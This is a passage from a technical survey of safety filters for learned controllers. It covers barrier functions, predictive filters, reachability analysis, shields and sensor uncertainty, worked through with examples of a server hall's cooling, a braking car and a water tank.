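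With only one constraint and no actuator limits, the filter needs no optimization software. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (Molnar, Kiss and colleagues, 2021) gives a closed formula that corrects the proposed command just enough to meet the condition. At 30 °C, the proposal of 0.1 falls short of the condition by 0.35. Each unit of cooling contributes 1.5 toward meeting it, so the correction is $0.35/1.5 \approx 0.23$, which again gives a command of one third.

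The formula also spreads a correction over several actuators. Suppose the hall has two cooling units, one twice as effective as the other, so that $\dot T = 1.0 - u_1 - 0.5u_2$. If the learned controller proposes 0.1 and 0 at 30 °C, the nearest permitted pair is 0.42 and 0.16, so the more effective unit gets twice the correction. "Nearest" refers only to geometric distance, so if one unit used much more electricity than the other, the safe correction that uses the least electricity could be quite different.

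### When commands take effect late

Now suppose that every cooling command, including the learned controller's, takes three minutes to reach the hall. The hall is at 30 °C, and no cooling has been ordered in the past three minutes. The filter orders one third, but the temperature climbs to 33 °C before any of that cooling arrives. No command issued at that point could have prevented this, because its cooling would also have arrived too late.

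Turning on the same filter earlier doesn't help. If the learned controller never orders cooling, the filter makes its first corrections when the hall is just above 28 °C. These corrections are small, and the hall has passed 31 °C by the time they take effect. The temperature again peaks at about 33 °C.

Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, explain that the current state is the wrong one to check, because a new command can affect the plant only after the delay. The filter should check the state the plant will be in when the command takes effect. Earlier commands already determine that state, so the filter can calculate it from the model. For the hall, if $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are the cooling levels ordered in each of the last three minutes, the predicted temperature is

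$$T_p = T + 3.0 - 1.5(u_1 + u_2 + u_3).$$

The predicted temperature changes by $1.0 - 1.5u$ per minute under the new command, as the actual temperature did when there was no delay, so the earlier proof works with $T_p$ in place of $T$. If no cooling is on its way, $T_p = T + 3.0$, so the filter starts to intervene at 25 °C instead of 28 °C. The hall must also start at 29 °C or below, the same boundary as for a fallback that takes three minutes to start.

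Molnar and colleagues give examples of delays ranging from milliseconds in robots to a few tenths of a second in automated vehicles and days in the control of epidemics. They also note that the surroundings can change during the delay. A filter can predict its own plant's state from the commands it has sent, but it has no such record for a pedestrian or, in the hall, for a sudden burst of computing work. Their proof requires a bound on the error in predicting such things.

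### Sampling and model error

The barrier condition has to hold at every instant, but a computer holds each command until the next update. In the hall with immediate cooling, this makes no difference if the readings are a minute apart, because the temperature moves at most a quarter of the way to the limit between readings. With readings five minutes apart, the filter would allow zero cooling at 28 °C, and the hall would be at 33 °C by the next reading. Hsu and colleagues' proof for barrier filters requires $\alpha(h)$ to be less than $h/\Delta t$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between updates. For five-minute readings, the slope of $\alpha$ must therefore be below 0.2, so 0.25 is too steep.

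That is enough in the hall because its temperature changes at a constant rate between readings. In most plants the rate itself changes, so a command that satisfies the condition at one reading may violate it before the next. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) adds a margin to the condition that covers the largest possible error between updates. A larger margin can require a stronger correction, so the paper tries to keep margins as small as possible. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares the current value of $h$ with its predicted value at the next update, and adds a margin proportional to the time between them. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves a weaker guarantee, that a plant with sufficiently frequent updates stays within a slightly enlarged set.

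Model error has a similar effect, but faster sampling doesn't remove it. Suppose new servers heat the hall by 1.2 °C a minute while the filter uses 1.0. If cooling acts immediately and the learned controller proposes none, the temperature passes the limit and settles at 32.8 °C, where the cooling the filter adds matches the real heating rate. The excess is the heating-rate error of 0.2 °C a minute divided by the slope of $\alpha$, so a slope of 1 would reduce it to 0.2 °C. With the three-minute delay, the hall settles at 33.4 °C because the predicted temperature is also 0.6 °C too low.

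*Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays* (2020) shows more generally that when the command has a bounded error, the system is guaranteed to stay in a larger set, though not in the original one. To protect the original set, the engineer has to include the error in the condition. If the condition uses a heating rate of 1.2 °C a minute, the hall stays below 32 °C at either heating rate. But when the true rate is 1.0, the hall settles at 31.2 °C, so the learned controller loses some of its range. Kiss and colleagues reduce this loss with a margin that is largest near the edge of the set and shrinks rapidly inside it.

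### Actuator limits and inertia

Above 34 °C the hall's filter would have to command more than full cooling, so its quadratic program has no solution. This does not contradict the theorem, because 34 °C is already outside the safe set. But with a badly chosen $h$, the program can have no solution even while the plant is within its limits.

For example, an obvious choice of $h$ for the car heading for a wall is the distance $d$, but its rate of change is $-v$, which doesn't contain the braking command. The command would therefore have no effect on whether the barrier condition holds. Braking affects the speed, which affects the distance, so the command first appears in the second derivative of $h$. Control engineers say that such a constraint has relative degree two. Position limits on robots usually have this property.

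Ames and colleagues describe a remedy called an exponential control barrier function, which applies the condition in stages. For the car, the first stage requires $\dot d + p_1 d \ge 0$, meaning that the speed may be at most $p_1$ times the distance. The second stage applies the barrier condition to that new quantity with slope $p_2$. If $b$ is the braking and $p_1 = p_2 = 1$, the result is

$$b \ge 2v - d.$$

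This condition now constrains the command, but it does not account for brake strength. At distance 8 and speed 4, a car whose brakes can deliver one unit must brake fully at once, but the condition allows it to coast. The braking that the condition requires then rises and exceeds one unit after 0.36 units of time. By then the program has no solution and the car can no longer stop in time.

Smaller values of $p_1$ and $p_2$ fix this but restrict the car's speed more than safety requires. With both at 0.25, the condition never requires more than one unit of braking for a car that starts within 16 units of the wall. But at distance 8 it limits the car to a speed of 2, although 4 would be safe.

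Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, criticize filters that assume unlimited force or assume that the controller can set the speed directly, although an instantaneous change of speed would require infinite force. They write that such filters may work at low speeds, but that their safety depends on tuning and is not guaranteed outside the tested cases.

A better function for the car is the distance left over after stopping:

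$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2}.$$

Under full braking this quantity doesn't change, so full braking always satisfies the condition and the program always has a solution. For the car, the formula takes one line of algebra to derive. Few plants are that simple, and several actuator and state limits can conflict even if the plant could meet each separately. Kiss and colleagues derive an exact test for one state limit combined with one actuator limit.

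### Backup barrier functions

The car's formula is an example of a general construction, which Chen and colleagues explain step by step. The engineer supplies a backup controller and a small set of states that it is known to keep safe, such as those in which the car has stopped. At each update, the filter simulates the backup controller from the current state $x$ over a fixed time $H$. If $\phi(x,t)$ is the simulated state after time $t$, the barrier function is

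$$h(x) = \min\left\{\min_{0 \le t \le H} h_C(\phi(x,t)),\; h_S(\phi(x,H))\right\},$$

where $h_C$ is the margin to the plant's limits and $h_S$ is the margin by which a state lies inside the small set. In words, $h$ is the smallest margin anywhere along the backup path, including its end. For the car with full braking as the backup, this gives $d - v^2/2$. For the server hall with immediate ordinary cooling and a fallback that takes three minutes to start, it gives $h = 29 - T$.

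The program always has a solution when $h \ge 0$, since it can choose the backup's own command, which respects the actuator limits by design. Under that command, the plant moves along the path the filter just simulated, and none of the margins ahead of it shrink. The proof assumes that the model is exact and that the backup keeps the plant inside the small set once the plant gets there.

The filter has to do more computation during operation, because it must calculate how the whole simulated path would shift if the current state were slightly different and impose a separate constraint at many points along that path. For a simple car with three state variables, Chen and colleagues report 1.4 milliseconds for the simulation and 3.6 for the quadratic program, compared with about half a millisecond when $h$ is available as a formula. For a quadrotor model with 16 state variables, the total was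 about 33 milliseconds, which allows about 30 updates a second.

The quality of the backup controller determines how much freedom the learned controller gets. In a lane-keeping example, a gentle backup produced a safe set noticeably smaller than the largest possible, while a more aggressive backup that also brought the car to a stop produced almost the largest. Chen and colleagues concede that the method handles adversarial disturbances poorly. In their example with two aircraft, the other plane keeps its heading.

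Later research extends the construction to less ideal conditions. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) simulates a backup whose command stays fixed between updates, as on a real computer. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses both errors in estimating the state and limits on the command.

### Predictive safety filters

A backup controller follows one fixed rule, which may be a poor way to reach safety from a particular state. A predictive safety filter searches for a plan instead. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), the filter solves for a sequence of $N$ commands at each step. Every predicted state must be within the limits, and the last one must lie in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the plant safe from then on. Among these plans, the filter picks one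 whose first command is closest to the learned controller's proposal. It applies only that command, then plans again.

In the server hall with immediate ordinary cooling, the terminal set can be every temperature up to 29 °C, from which the slow-starting fallback is known to work. If the plan is three minutes long and the hall is at 29.5 °C, the learned controller might propose $u = 0.2$. Two minutes of full cooling can lower the temperature by only 1.0 °C, so the hall must be at 30 °C or below after the first minute to reach the terminal set by the end of the plan. The filter therefore raises the command to one third.

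With such plans the hall can be as warm as 30.5 °C, because three minutes of full cooling will bring it to 29 °C. A rule that relied only on the fallback could allow no more than 29 °C. The extra 1.5 °C depends on the ordinary cooling working as planned. If its valve jammed shut at 30.5 °C, the fallback would start too late.

If a predictive filter can't find a new plan, it keeps following the previous one, as Black-Box Simplex does. If that plan runs out, the known controller takes over. A predictive filter can also alter the learned controller's command, while Black-Box Simplex can only accept or reject it.

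With an inexact model, the plant drifts away from the planned path. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore plan against tighter limits, which shrink further with each step into the future. The tightening at step $i$ is

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets its size and $\rho$, a number below 1, describes how quickly feedback can correct a deviation. With their values, $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the plan can use only about 62% of each limit by the twentieth step. The unused part leaves room for corrections, so a new plan will still exist after a small prediction error.

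Wabersich and Zeilinger's theorem guarantees that if the model error stays within a small enough bound at all times with probability $p$, and a plan exists at the start, the plant stays safe at all times with probability at least $p$. The theorem proves that such a bound exists but doesn't give its value. In their demonstration, they chose the tightening by running random simulations. The simulated pendulum had to swing up to 180° without passing 185°, although the initial data covered only the area around its lowest position. It succeeded after eight attempts without breaking any limits, while the same learning method broke them without the filter. This result supports the method for one simulated plant but doesn't test the probability in the theorem.

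Fairly small departures from the model can also leave the filter with no plan, not even the rest of the old one. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a second planning problem that allows violations of the limits but penalizes them, so it always has a solution. They prove that the smallest achievable penalty behaves like a barrier function, so following the solution brings the plant back toward states from which the original filter works, though the plant may break a limit before it gets there.

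### Computing the largest recoverable set

Each method so far protects a set of states that depends on a particular fallback, plan length or formula. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes the set of all states from which some controller could keep the plant safe. It models safety as a game in which the controller acts to keep the plant within its limits and the disturbance acts to push it past them.

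Let $m(x)$ be the margin to the nearest limit, with negative values for states that break one. Hsu and colleagues give the calculation in discrete time, with $F(x,u,w)$ for the next state under command $u$ and disturbance $w$:

$$V_k(x) = \min\left\{m(x),\; \max_u \min_w V_{k+1}\big(F(x,u,w)\big)\right\}.$$

The computation starts from the last step, where $V = m$, and works backward until the values stop changing. $V(x)$ is then the smallest margin the plant will have after starting from $x$, given the best control and the worst disturbance at every step. The largest recoverable set consists of all states with $V(x) \ge 0$.

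For the car, the result is again $v^2 \le 2d$. If worn brakes might deliver between 0.8 and 1 unit when fully applied, the worst-case disturbance is always 0.8, and the set shrinks to $v^2 \le 1.6d$.

The calculation normally stores $V$ on a grid that covers the whole state space. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points, six need a trillion, and the quadrotor's 16 would need $10^{32}$. Chen and colleagues put the practical limit at four or five variables, and Hsu and colleagues at six. For the three-variable car, the calculation took 37 seconds and was finished before operation, so the filter only has to look up values while the car is running. The method works well for small plants, but engineers can use it on large ones only if they split them into parts or accept an approximation.

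### How altering compares with switching

Hsu and colleagues show that one theorem, a general form of the Simplex induction, covers all these filters. The theorem requires that the monitor accept a command only if the fallback could still keep the plant safe afterwards. It also requires that, whenever the fallback's own command passes the monitor, the filter send a command that passes too.

Under this account, a barrier filter also has a fallback, even if nobody programmed one. The fallback is the command that makes $h$ rise fastest, which in the server hall is full cooling. The filter may never send this command, but the proof assumes that it can. Switching to a fallback and altering the command therefore require the same kinds of assumptions about the plant, but differ in how they intervene and what they must compute.

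| Method | States it protects | Prepared before operation | Computed at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Those from which the fallback is proved to recover | The set and its proof | Whether the next state is in the set |
| Control barrier function | Those where $h \ge 0$ | A valid formula for $h$ | A small quadratic program |
| Backup barrier function | Those from which the backup reaches a small safe set | The backup and the small set | A simulation and a larger quadratic program |
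| Predictive safety filter | Those from which some short plan reaches a terminal set | The terminal set and the tightened limits | A complete plan |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | All those from which recovery is possible | A table of values for the whole state space | A lookup |

Altering the command avoids the abrupt changes and rapid alternation that switching between controllers can cause. Hsu and colleagues note that it also combines well with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, because $V$ is a valid control barrier function where it is smooth. The combination can provide both the largest recoverable set and gradual corrections.

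Switching has an advantage if the learned controller has failed permanently. Under the barrier filter, the hall slowly warms to 32 °C and stays there, with almost no margin for a wrong heating rate or an inaccurate thermometer. After a switch, the fallback cools the hall again. Switching can also use separate equipment, while a filter that alters the command normally sends it to the same actuators. For a plant like the hall, it would make sense to use both, with a barrier filter for everyday corrections and a switch if they go on too long.

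### Learned barrier functions

For large plants, the hardest part of building a barrier filter is finding a valid $h$. Engineers can search for one among polynomials, but Chen and colleagues put the limit of that method at about eight to ten state variables. A neural network can represent $h$ for much larger plants. Engineers can train it without a grid, using a simulator, examples of safe and unsafe states, or recordings of expert operators.

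How well a network learns depends heavily on the training signal. The 2023 review by Hsu and colleagues describes networks trained only on whether each run ended in failure. These learn slowly and need many failures, which is impractical on real equipment. Training on the margin to the limit works better because near misses are then informative too.

A trained network gives only an approximate $h$, which is not enough for the barrier proof. The proof requires a permitted command at every state in the set, but training makes errors small only on the states it used. If a network for the hall placed the edge of the set at 32.5 °C instead of 32 °C, the filter could hold the hall just below 32.5 °C while every runtime check passed. Hsu and colleagues state that filters based on such networks have no guarantees, although the networks have been useful in practice.

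Engineers can recover some or all of the guarantee by checking the trained network. For example, Damare and colleagues' neural certificate for the power grid had to pass a solver's check that it met the conditions defining a certificate. Another method tests a dense sample of states and covers the gaps between them with a bound on how quickly the network's output can change. For a fixed spacing, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so this check can face the same obstacle that led engineers to use a network. Statistical theory can instead bound the probability of failure under conditions like those in training.

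A more promising approach, described by Hsu and colleagues, uses a learned controller as the fallback and checks it by reachability analysis at each step, much as Black-Box Simplex checks its plans. The guarantee comes from the check rather than the network, so a bad network causes unnecessary interventions but can't make the filter pass an unsafe command. That guarantee is as strong as an ordinary reachability proof and depends just as much on the plant model.

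Learning can also improve the model instead of replacing the barrier. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) writes the backup condition using running estimates of the plant's unknown parameters, which in the hall would include the heating rate. An estimate can be wrong just after the servers change, so the filter still needs a margin for the error. As the estimate improves, that margin can shrink and the learned controller can use more of the safe set.

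## Proofs about shields computed from a finite model

A barrier filter needs a formula for the edge of the permitted set, and good formulas are hard to find. If the plant has a finite number of states and commands, a computer can instead check every case to work out which commands to permit. Engineers call the result a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trying commands and receiving a numerical reward for the results.

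### From a written rule to permitted commands

The engineer first writes a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For the server hall it is $G(T \le 32)$, where $G$ means "at every step". Temporal logic can also express rules about timing. The main example of Alshiekh and colleagues is a hot-water tank whose inflow valve has to stay in each new position for at least three seconds. For closing the valve, the rule is

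$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big),$$

where $X$ means "one step later". If the valve is open now and closed in one second, it must also be closed in two and three seconds. The method accepts only safety specifications, which are those whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. "The hall eventually cools down" doesn't qualify, because no finite wait can prove it false.

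The engineer also supplies an abstraction, a finite model of what the plant might do after each command. It can be crude, as long as it includes everything the real plant can do. In the tank's model, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open.

An algorithm then combines the specification and the abstraction into a game. The controller picks commands, the environment picks any outcome that the abstraction allows, and the environment wins if it can force a violation. The winning region contains the states from which the controller can avoid violations forever, whatever the environment does. It is the finite counterpart of the largest recoverable set. The shield permits a command if every possible outcome is in the winning region.

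### The server hall as a game

Suppose the monitor rounds the hall's temperature up to a whole degree, and the controller's only two commands are to turn the cooling off or on. While the cooling is off, the reading rises one degree a minute. After it is turned on, the reading keeps rising at that rate for three minutes while the equipment starts, then stays the same or falls by one degree each minute. The state consists of the reading and the start-up time left, which is three minutes when the cooling is off.

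The algorithm begins with every state at 32 °C or below. It then repeatedly deletes the states in which neither command is certain to lead to a remaining state.

| Round | States deleted | Temperature a minute later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 °C with 1, 2 or 3 minutes left | 33 °C |
| 2 | 31 °C with 2 or 3 minutes left | 32 °C, cooling not yet running |
| 3 | 30 °C with 3 minutes left | 31 °C, at least 2 minutes left |
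| 4 | None | |

The remaining states are the winning region. Commanding "on" at 29 °C still works, but "off" leads to 30 °C with three minutes left, a state the algorithm has deleted. The shield therefore permits "off" only up to 28 °C, the same threshold as in the temperature-only switching rule. Unlike that rule, which needed a formula specific to this hall, the algorithm would work unchanged on any finite model.

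### Restricting the choice or correcting it

A preemptive shield offers the learned controller only permitted commands (action masking). At 29 °C with the cooling off, the only one is "on". A post-posed shield lets the controller choose "off" and then sends "on" instead (action replacement). It requires no change to the controller, so it also works with one that has finished training. The controller can also rank several commands, and the shield takes the first permitted one.

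Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the plant never violates the specification as long as it behaves as the abstraction allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. For every command it blocks, there is some plant, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which that command could lead to an unavoidable violation.

### The water-tank experiment

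The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The game, including the valve rule, has 602 states. The shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away before a closed valve may open again.

Alshiekh and colleagues simulated a water tank whose energy use depended on the water level in a way the controller had to learn. They trained two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, each with and without a post-posed shield. The shield took less than a second to compute. All four versions learned an optimal way to run the tank, but the shielded ones learned it in significantly less time. Alshiekh and colleagues don't report how many runs they did, so it's hard to tell how much of the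 difference was due to chance.

In their other tests, an unshielded simulated car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield enforced two rules about when a submarine may surface and left the score about the same. In a larger grid world with a moving opponent, however, the shielded learner found the best route only if it ranked three moves at a time and received no penalty for corrected moves. It settled on a worse route with the other shield settings. The design of a shield can therefore affect what a controller learns even when the safety guarantee is the same.

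### Training with the shield on

A controller in training tries many bad commands, some at random. The shield's guarantee doesn't depend on how the controller chooses commands, so it holds from the first attempt. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the controller still learns to do its job well.

Alshiekh and colleagues answer it by treating the plant and the shield together as a new plant. Any algorithm that would converge on an ordinary learning problem then also converges on this one. The argument has three conditions:

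- The plant must be a Markov decision process, meaning that the current state and command fix the probability of each next state.
- The learner must see the shield's state as well as the plant's. The tank's shield keeps track of how long ago the valve moved. A learner that saw only the water level would find the same command sometimes overridden and sometimes not.
- The rule for choosing replacement commands must stay the same throughout training, though it may be random.

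This argument applies only if the learning algorithm already has a convergence guarantee, which algorithms that train deep neural networks often lack. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) states that shields that reject commands lack convergence guarantees in deep reinforcement learning. It proposes a differentiable shield that makes the controller's policy safer instead of rejecting its choices, and claims a convergence guarantee for it.

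The shield also has to stay on after training. If the learner receives the replacement command's reward, it can keep proposing the unsafe command without penalty. A penalty may teach it to avoid unsafe commands, but doesn't guarantee that it will avoid all of them.

### Replacing the opponent with probabilities

The environment in a safety game can pick any possible outcome, however unlikely. If the hall's cooling fails to start even once in a million attempts, the environment can make it fail every time, and the winning region then contains no state with the cooling off. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use probabilities instead of an opponent. For each command $a$, a program computes the risk $p(a)$, the lowest achievable probability of later reaching an unsafe state. The shield permits $a$ if

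$$\delta\,p(a) \le \min_{a'} p(a').$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield allows commands up to twice as risky as the safest one. With $\delta = 1$ it allows only the safest commands, and with $\delta = 0$ it allows all of them.

This rule lowers the risk but doesn't cap it. If the safest command has a 40% risk, the rule still allows one with an 80% risk at $\delta = 0.5$. The calculation also assumes the best possible choices afterwards, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices could make a violation very likely.

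They calculate the risk over only the next ten steps, partly because the probability of a violation over unlimited time is often one. Suppose the hall has an independent 0.1% risk of overheating in every ten-minute period. The chance that it overheats at least once in a week is about 64%. If the risk is one in a million per period, the chance is still about 5% a year. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for cars, where the most dangerous events may be too rare to affect the statistics.

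A ten-step horizon can also miss dangers that develop more slowly. Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the game *Pac-Man*, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four ghosts in the largest maze, the player never won. The ghosts could take more than ten steps to surround the player, so the shield reacted too late.

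### Limits on the total risk

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both enforce a cap on total risk for every controller and leave alone every controller that already respects the cap. Suppose a coin toss sends a plant to state A or state B, each state has one harmless command and one that always causes failure, and the cap is 50%. A controller that would choose the harmful command in only one of the states is within the cap, but one that would choose it in both exceeds it. Each run reaches only one of the states, so when the controller chooses the harmful command, the shield can't determine whether the controller would have done the same in the other state.

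Their solution starts from a shield that permits only the safest commands. It adds others one at a time, each tied to the history that led to it, and only if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. In a simulated power-management problem with a limit of 5%, a controller that ignored safety failed 47.9% of the time, and an additive version of the $\delta$-shield made no difference. The new shield, built up during operation, reduced the failure rate to 4.7% while permitting 84% of the proposed commands. A classical shield, which allowed no avoidable risk, permitted 77%. The gain depends on the plant. In a small slippery corridor with the same limit, the new shield was no more permissive than the classical one.

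The proof assumes that the model is known exactly and that at least one controller can meet the limit. If the plant has some unavoidable risk every minute, no controller can meet such a limit over unlimited operation.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) also requires the controller to divide a given budget of permitted risk among the possible next states before knowing which will occur. In the coin example, the controller would have to commit the budget to A or B before the toss. This supplies the information the shield lacked, and under mild assumptions the shield then permits every safe policy and no unsafe one.

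### Models that grow too large

With readings from 20 to 32 °C and four possible start-up times, the hall has 52 states. Six halls that share a chiller have $52^6$, or about 20 billion. Jansen and colleagues faced a similar problem with *Pac-Man*, where the full model of a classic maze has about $10^{50}$ states. They reduced this to about $10^{12}$ by leaving out everything irrelevant to safety, such as which dots the player had eaten. They then analysed each ghost separately and ignored those too far away to matter. The largest maze took about six hours. They could analyse the ghosts separately because the ghosts move independently, but halls that compete for one chiller would be harder to separate.

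*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the problem into smaller models that share information and computes their shields in parallel. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) divides a continuous state space into cells and compresses the finished shield into a decision tree, since the shield often permits the same commands in neighbouring cells. The tool approximates the hardest parts of the calculation by simulation, so its result is less certain than an exact proof.

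An online shield avoids most of the work by checking only the commands available in the current state, over a limited number of future steps. If it checks too few steps, it can permit an unsafe command. For example, if the hall's shield checked only three minutes ahead, it would permit "off" at 29 °C, because the temperature would not pass 32 °C until the fourth minute. For a complicated plant, engineers may not know how many steps are enough.

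### Models that leave something out

Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the controller. This makes sense for the proof, which covers only plants that match the abstraction, but in practice the shield permits every command once the plant does something the abstraction rules out.

Suppose new servers heat the hall by 1.2 °C a minute. A hall at 27.9 °C, which the monitor reads as 28 °C, could reach 29.1 °C a minute later, which the monitor reads as 30 °C. The abstraction doesn't allow a rise of two degrees, so the shield would stop restricting the controller just as the hall became dangerous. Engineers could treat such a reading as an alarm and turn on the cooling, but the temperature would still peak at 32.7 °C.

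A wider abstraction that allowed a rise of one or two degrees a minute would restore the guarantee, but the shield would then permit "off" only up to 24 °C, although the exact threshold for this heating rate is 27.2 °C. Steps of a tenth of a degree would recover the lost range but require about ten times as many states, which would make the growth problem worse.

Several recent methods learn part of the model from data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use samples to calculate a range for each probability and design the shield for the worst values in those ranges. If the ranges contain the true values with 99% confidence, the limit on risk also holds with at least 99% confidence. In their experiments, shields based on single best estimates could break the limit.

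*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) recomputes the shield during training as the probability ranges narrow. If a command's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks it, but the controller may then never collect the data that would show the command to be safe. An optimistic shield permits the command, though the true risk may exceed the limit. The method assumes that engineers already know which states can follow which. If the model omits the possibility that the compressor fails to start, more data will improve the other probability estimates but will not add the missing failure.

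*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) claims to be the first to provide a shield with guarantees over unlimited time for plants with continuous states and unknown behaviour. Some of the earlier methods it reviews gave guarantees for only a single step.

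## Proofs about what the sensors must provide

The proofs for switching, barrier filters and shields all check the plant's true state, but a real monitor only has sensor readings. Four things can go wrong with them:

- The error can be bounded. For example, a thermometer may be wrong by up to 0.5 °C but never by more.
- A reading can arrive late, so that it describes the plant as it was some time ago.
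- A fault can be random, with a known probability but no firm limit on its size.
- Somebody can falsify a reading and choose whatever value does the most harm.

A margin deals with the first two. Random faults leave some probability of failure, and falsified readings require extra sensors.

### Bounded errors and late readings

If the server hall's thermometer can be wrong by 0.5 °C, a hall that reads 28.0 °C may really be at 28.5 °C. Four minutes without cooling would then take it to 32.5 °C. The monitor therefore has to switch at a lower reading:

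$$32 - 1.0 \times (1 + 3) - 0.5 = 27.5\ ^\circ\mathrm{C}.$$

The learned controller can lose twice that much range, because the thermometer can also read too high. The thermometer may read 27.6 °C when the hall is at 27.1 °C, which starts the fallback even though the hall is 0.9 °C below the exact threshold. The learned controller is certain to keep control only at 27.0 °C or below.

A reading that is one minute old requires another 1.0 °C of margin, since the hall may have warmed by that much. The monitor can reduce some of this extra margin by predicting the current temperature from the commands it has sent since the reading, as filters for delayed commands do, but the prediction's accuracy is limited by that of the model and the actuators.

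### Barrier filters with uncertain readings

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a similar margin to the barrier condition. Let $\hat x$ be the estimated state and $\epsilon$ the largest possible error in it. The filter must find a command $u$ for which

$$\dot h(\hat x,u) - \epsilon\,(k_1 + k_2\|u\|) \ge -\alpha(h(\hat x)).$$

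Here $k_2$ bounds how quickly the command's effect on $h$ changes with the state, and $k_1$ does the same for the rest of the condition.

For the hall with immediate cooling and $\alpha(h) = 0.25h$, $k_1$ is 0.25 and $k_2$ is zero. With an error of up to 0.5 °C, the minimum cooling permitted at a reading of 30 °C rises from 0.33 to 0.42, the same as for an accurate reading of 30.5 °C.

The $k_2$ term matters when the actuators work better in some states than in others, because a larger command then has a less certain effect. If the uncertainty per unit of command is larger than the effect itself, the filter can't rely on the actuators, so the condition holds only where the plant would be safe enough without them. Dean and colleagues use this to calculate the largest tolerable error in each state, which an engineer can treat as a sensor specification. Their formula contains a factor of two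 for the same reason that the hall loses twice the thermometer's error.

They tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to keep its balance. A model trained on 800 labelled camera images estimated its position and tilt. The Segway left its safe set with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside with the new filter, which was configured for errors up to 0.2. The largest error in the safe run was 0.201, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover that run. They also estimated the constants in the margin by sampling, which doesn't prove that the constants are large enough.

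The theorem assumes that each measurement determines the whole state, but a single camera image doesn't show speed. It also assumes that the error bound holds in every state, whereas most analyses of machine learning concern average errors. In the error model that Dean and colleagues use, part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples near the current state, so adding images of a level Segway wouldn't reduce that part for one that is tipping over.

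Later research relaxes some of these requirements. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) designs a robust filter without needing to know the size of the error. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* keeps the estimated state inside a smaller set, with enough margin to keep the true state safe, and proves that some command within the actuators' limits can always keep the estimate there. Corrections to the estimate from new measurements could make the command chatter near the edge of the set, and an extra margin helped to prevent this.

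A filter may not need the whole state either. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) shows that for linear plants the barrier condition depends only on certain combinations of the state variables, so an estimator can leave out the rest.

### When a neural network estimates the state

A tiny change in a camera image can cause a large error in a neural network that reads it. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) addresses this by combining network verification with a safety filter. It assumes an attacker can change each number in the network's input by at most a known amount. At every step, a verification tool computes bounds on all the estimates the network could have produced from the original image. The filter widens these bounds by the network's ordinary error to get a box of states that contains the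 true state.

The filter then uses a Hamilton-Jacobi table to check the proposed command for every state in the box. If the command fails for any of them, the filter sends the command with the best worst case. That command may also fail for some states in the box, but Rober and colleagues prove that the plant still stays safe under two conditions. Near the edge of the safe set, the same direction of command must be safer throughout the uncertain region. The box must also be small enough that it doesn't reach places where the opposite command is needed. The hall meets both conditions easily because more cooling is safer at every temperature near the limit. A robot that may be close to either the left or the right wall has no direction of command that is safer in both cases. Engineers can check the first condition in advance, but the filter has to check the second at every step. The proof covers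 only plants with a single command variable.

In a simulation, an aircraft taxied along a runway using images of 8 by 16 pixels. Small changes to the images steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, but the filter kept it on. For about three metres, the computed box extended past the runway's edge, and the filter responded with the sharpest possible turn away from that edge. Rober and colleagues sampled 100,000 trajectories consistent with the computed boxes, and all of them stayed on the runway. Each step took about 0.03 seconds.

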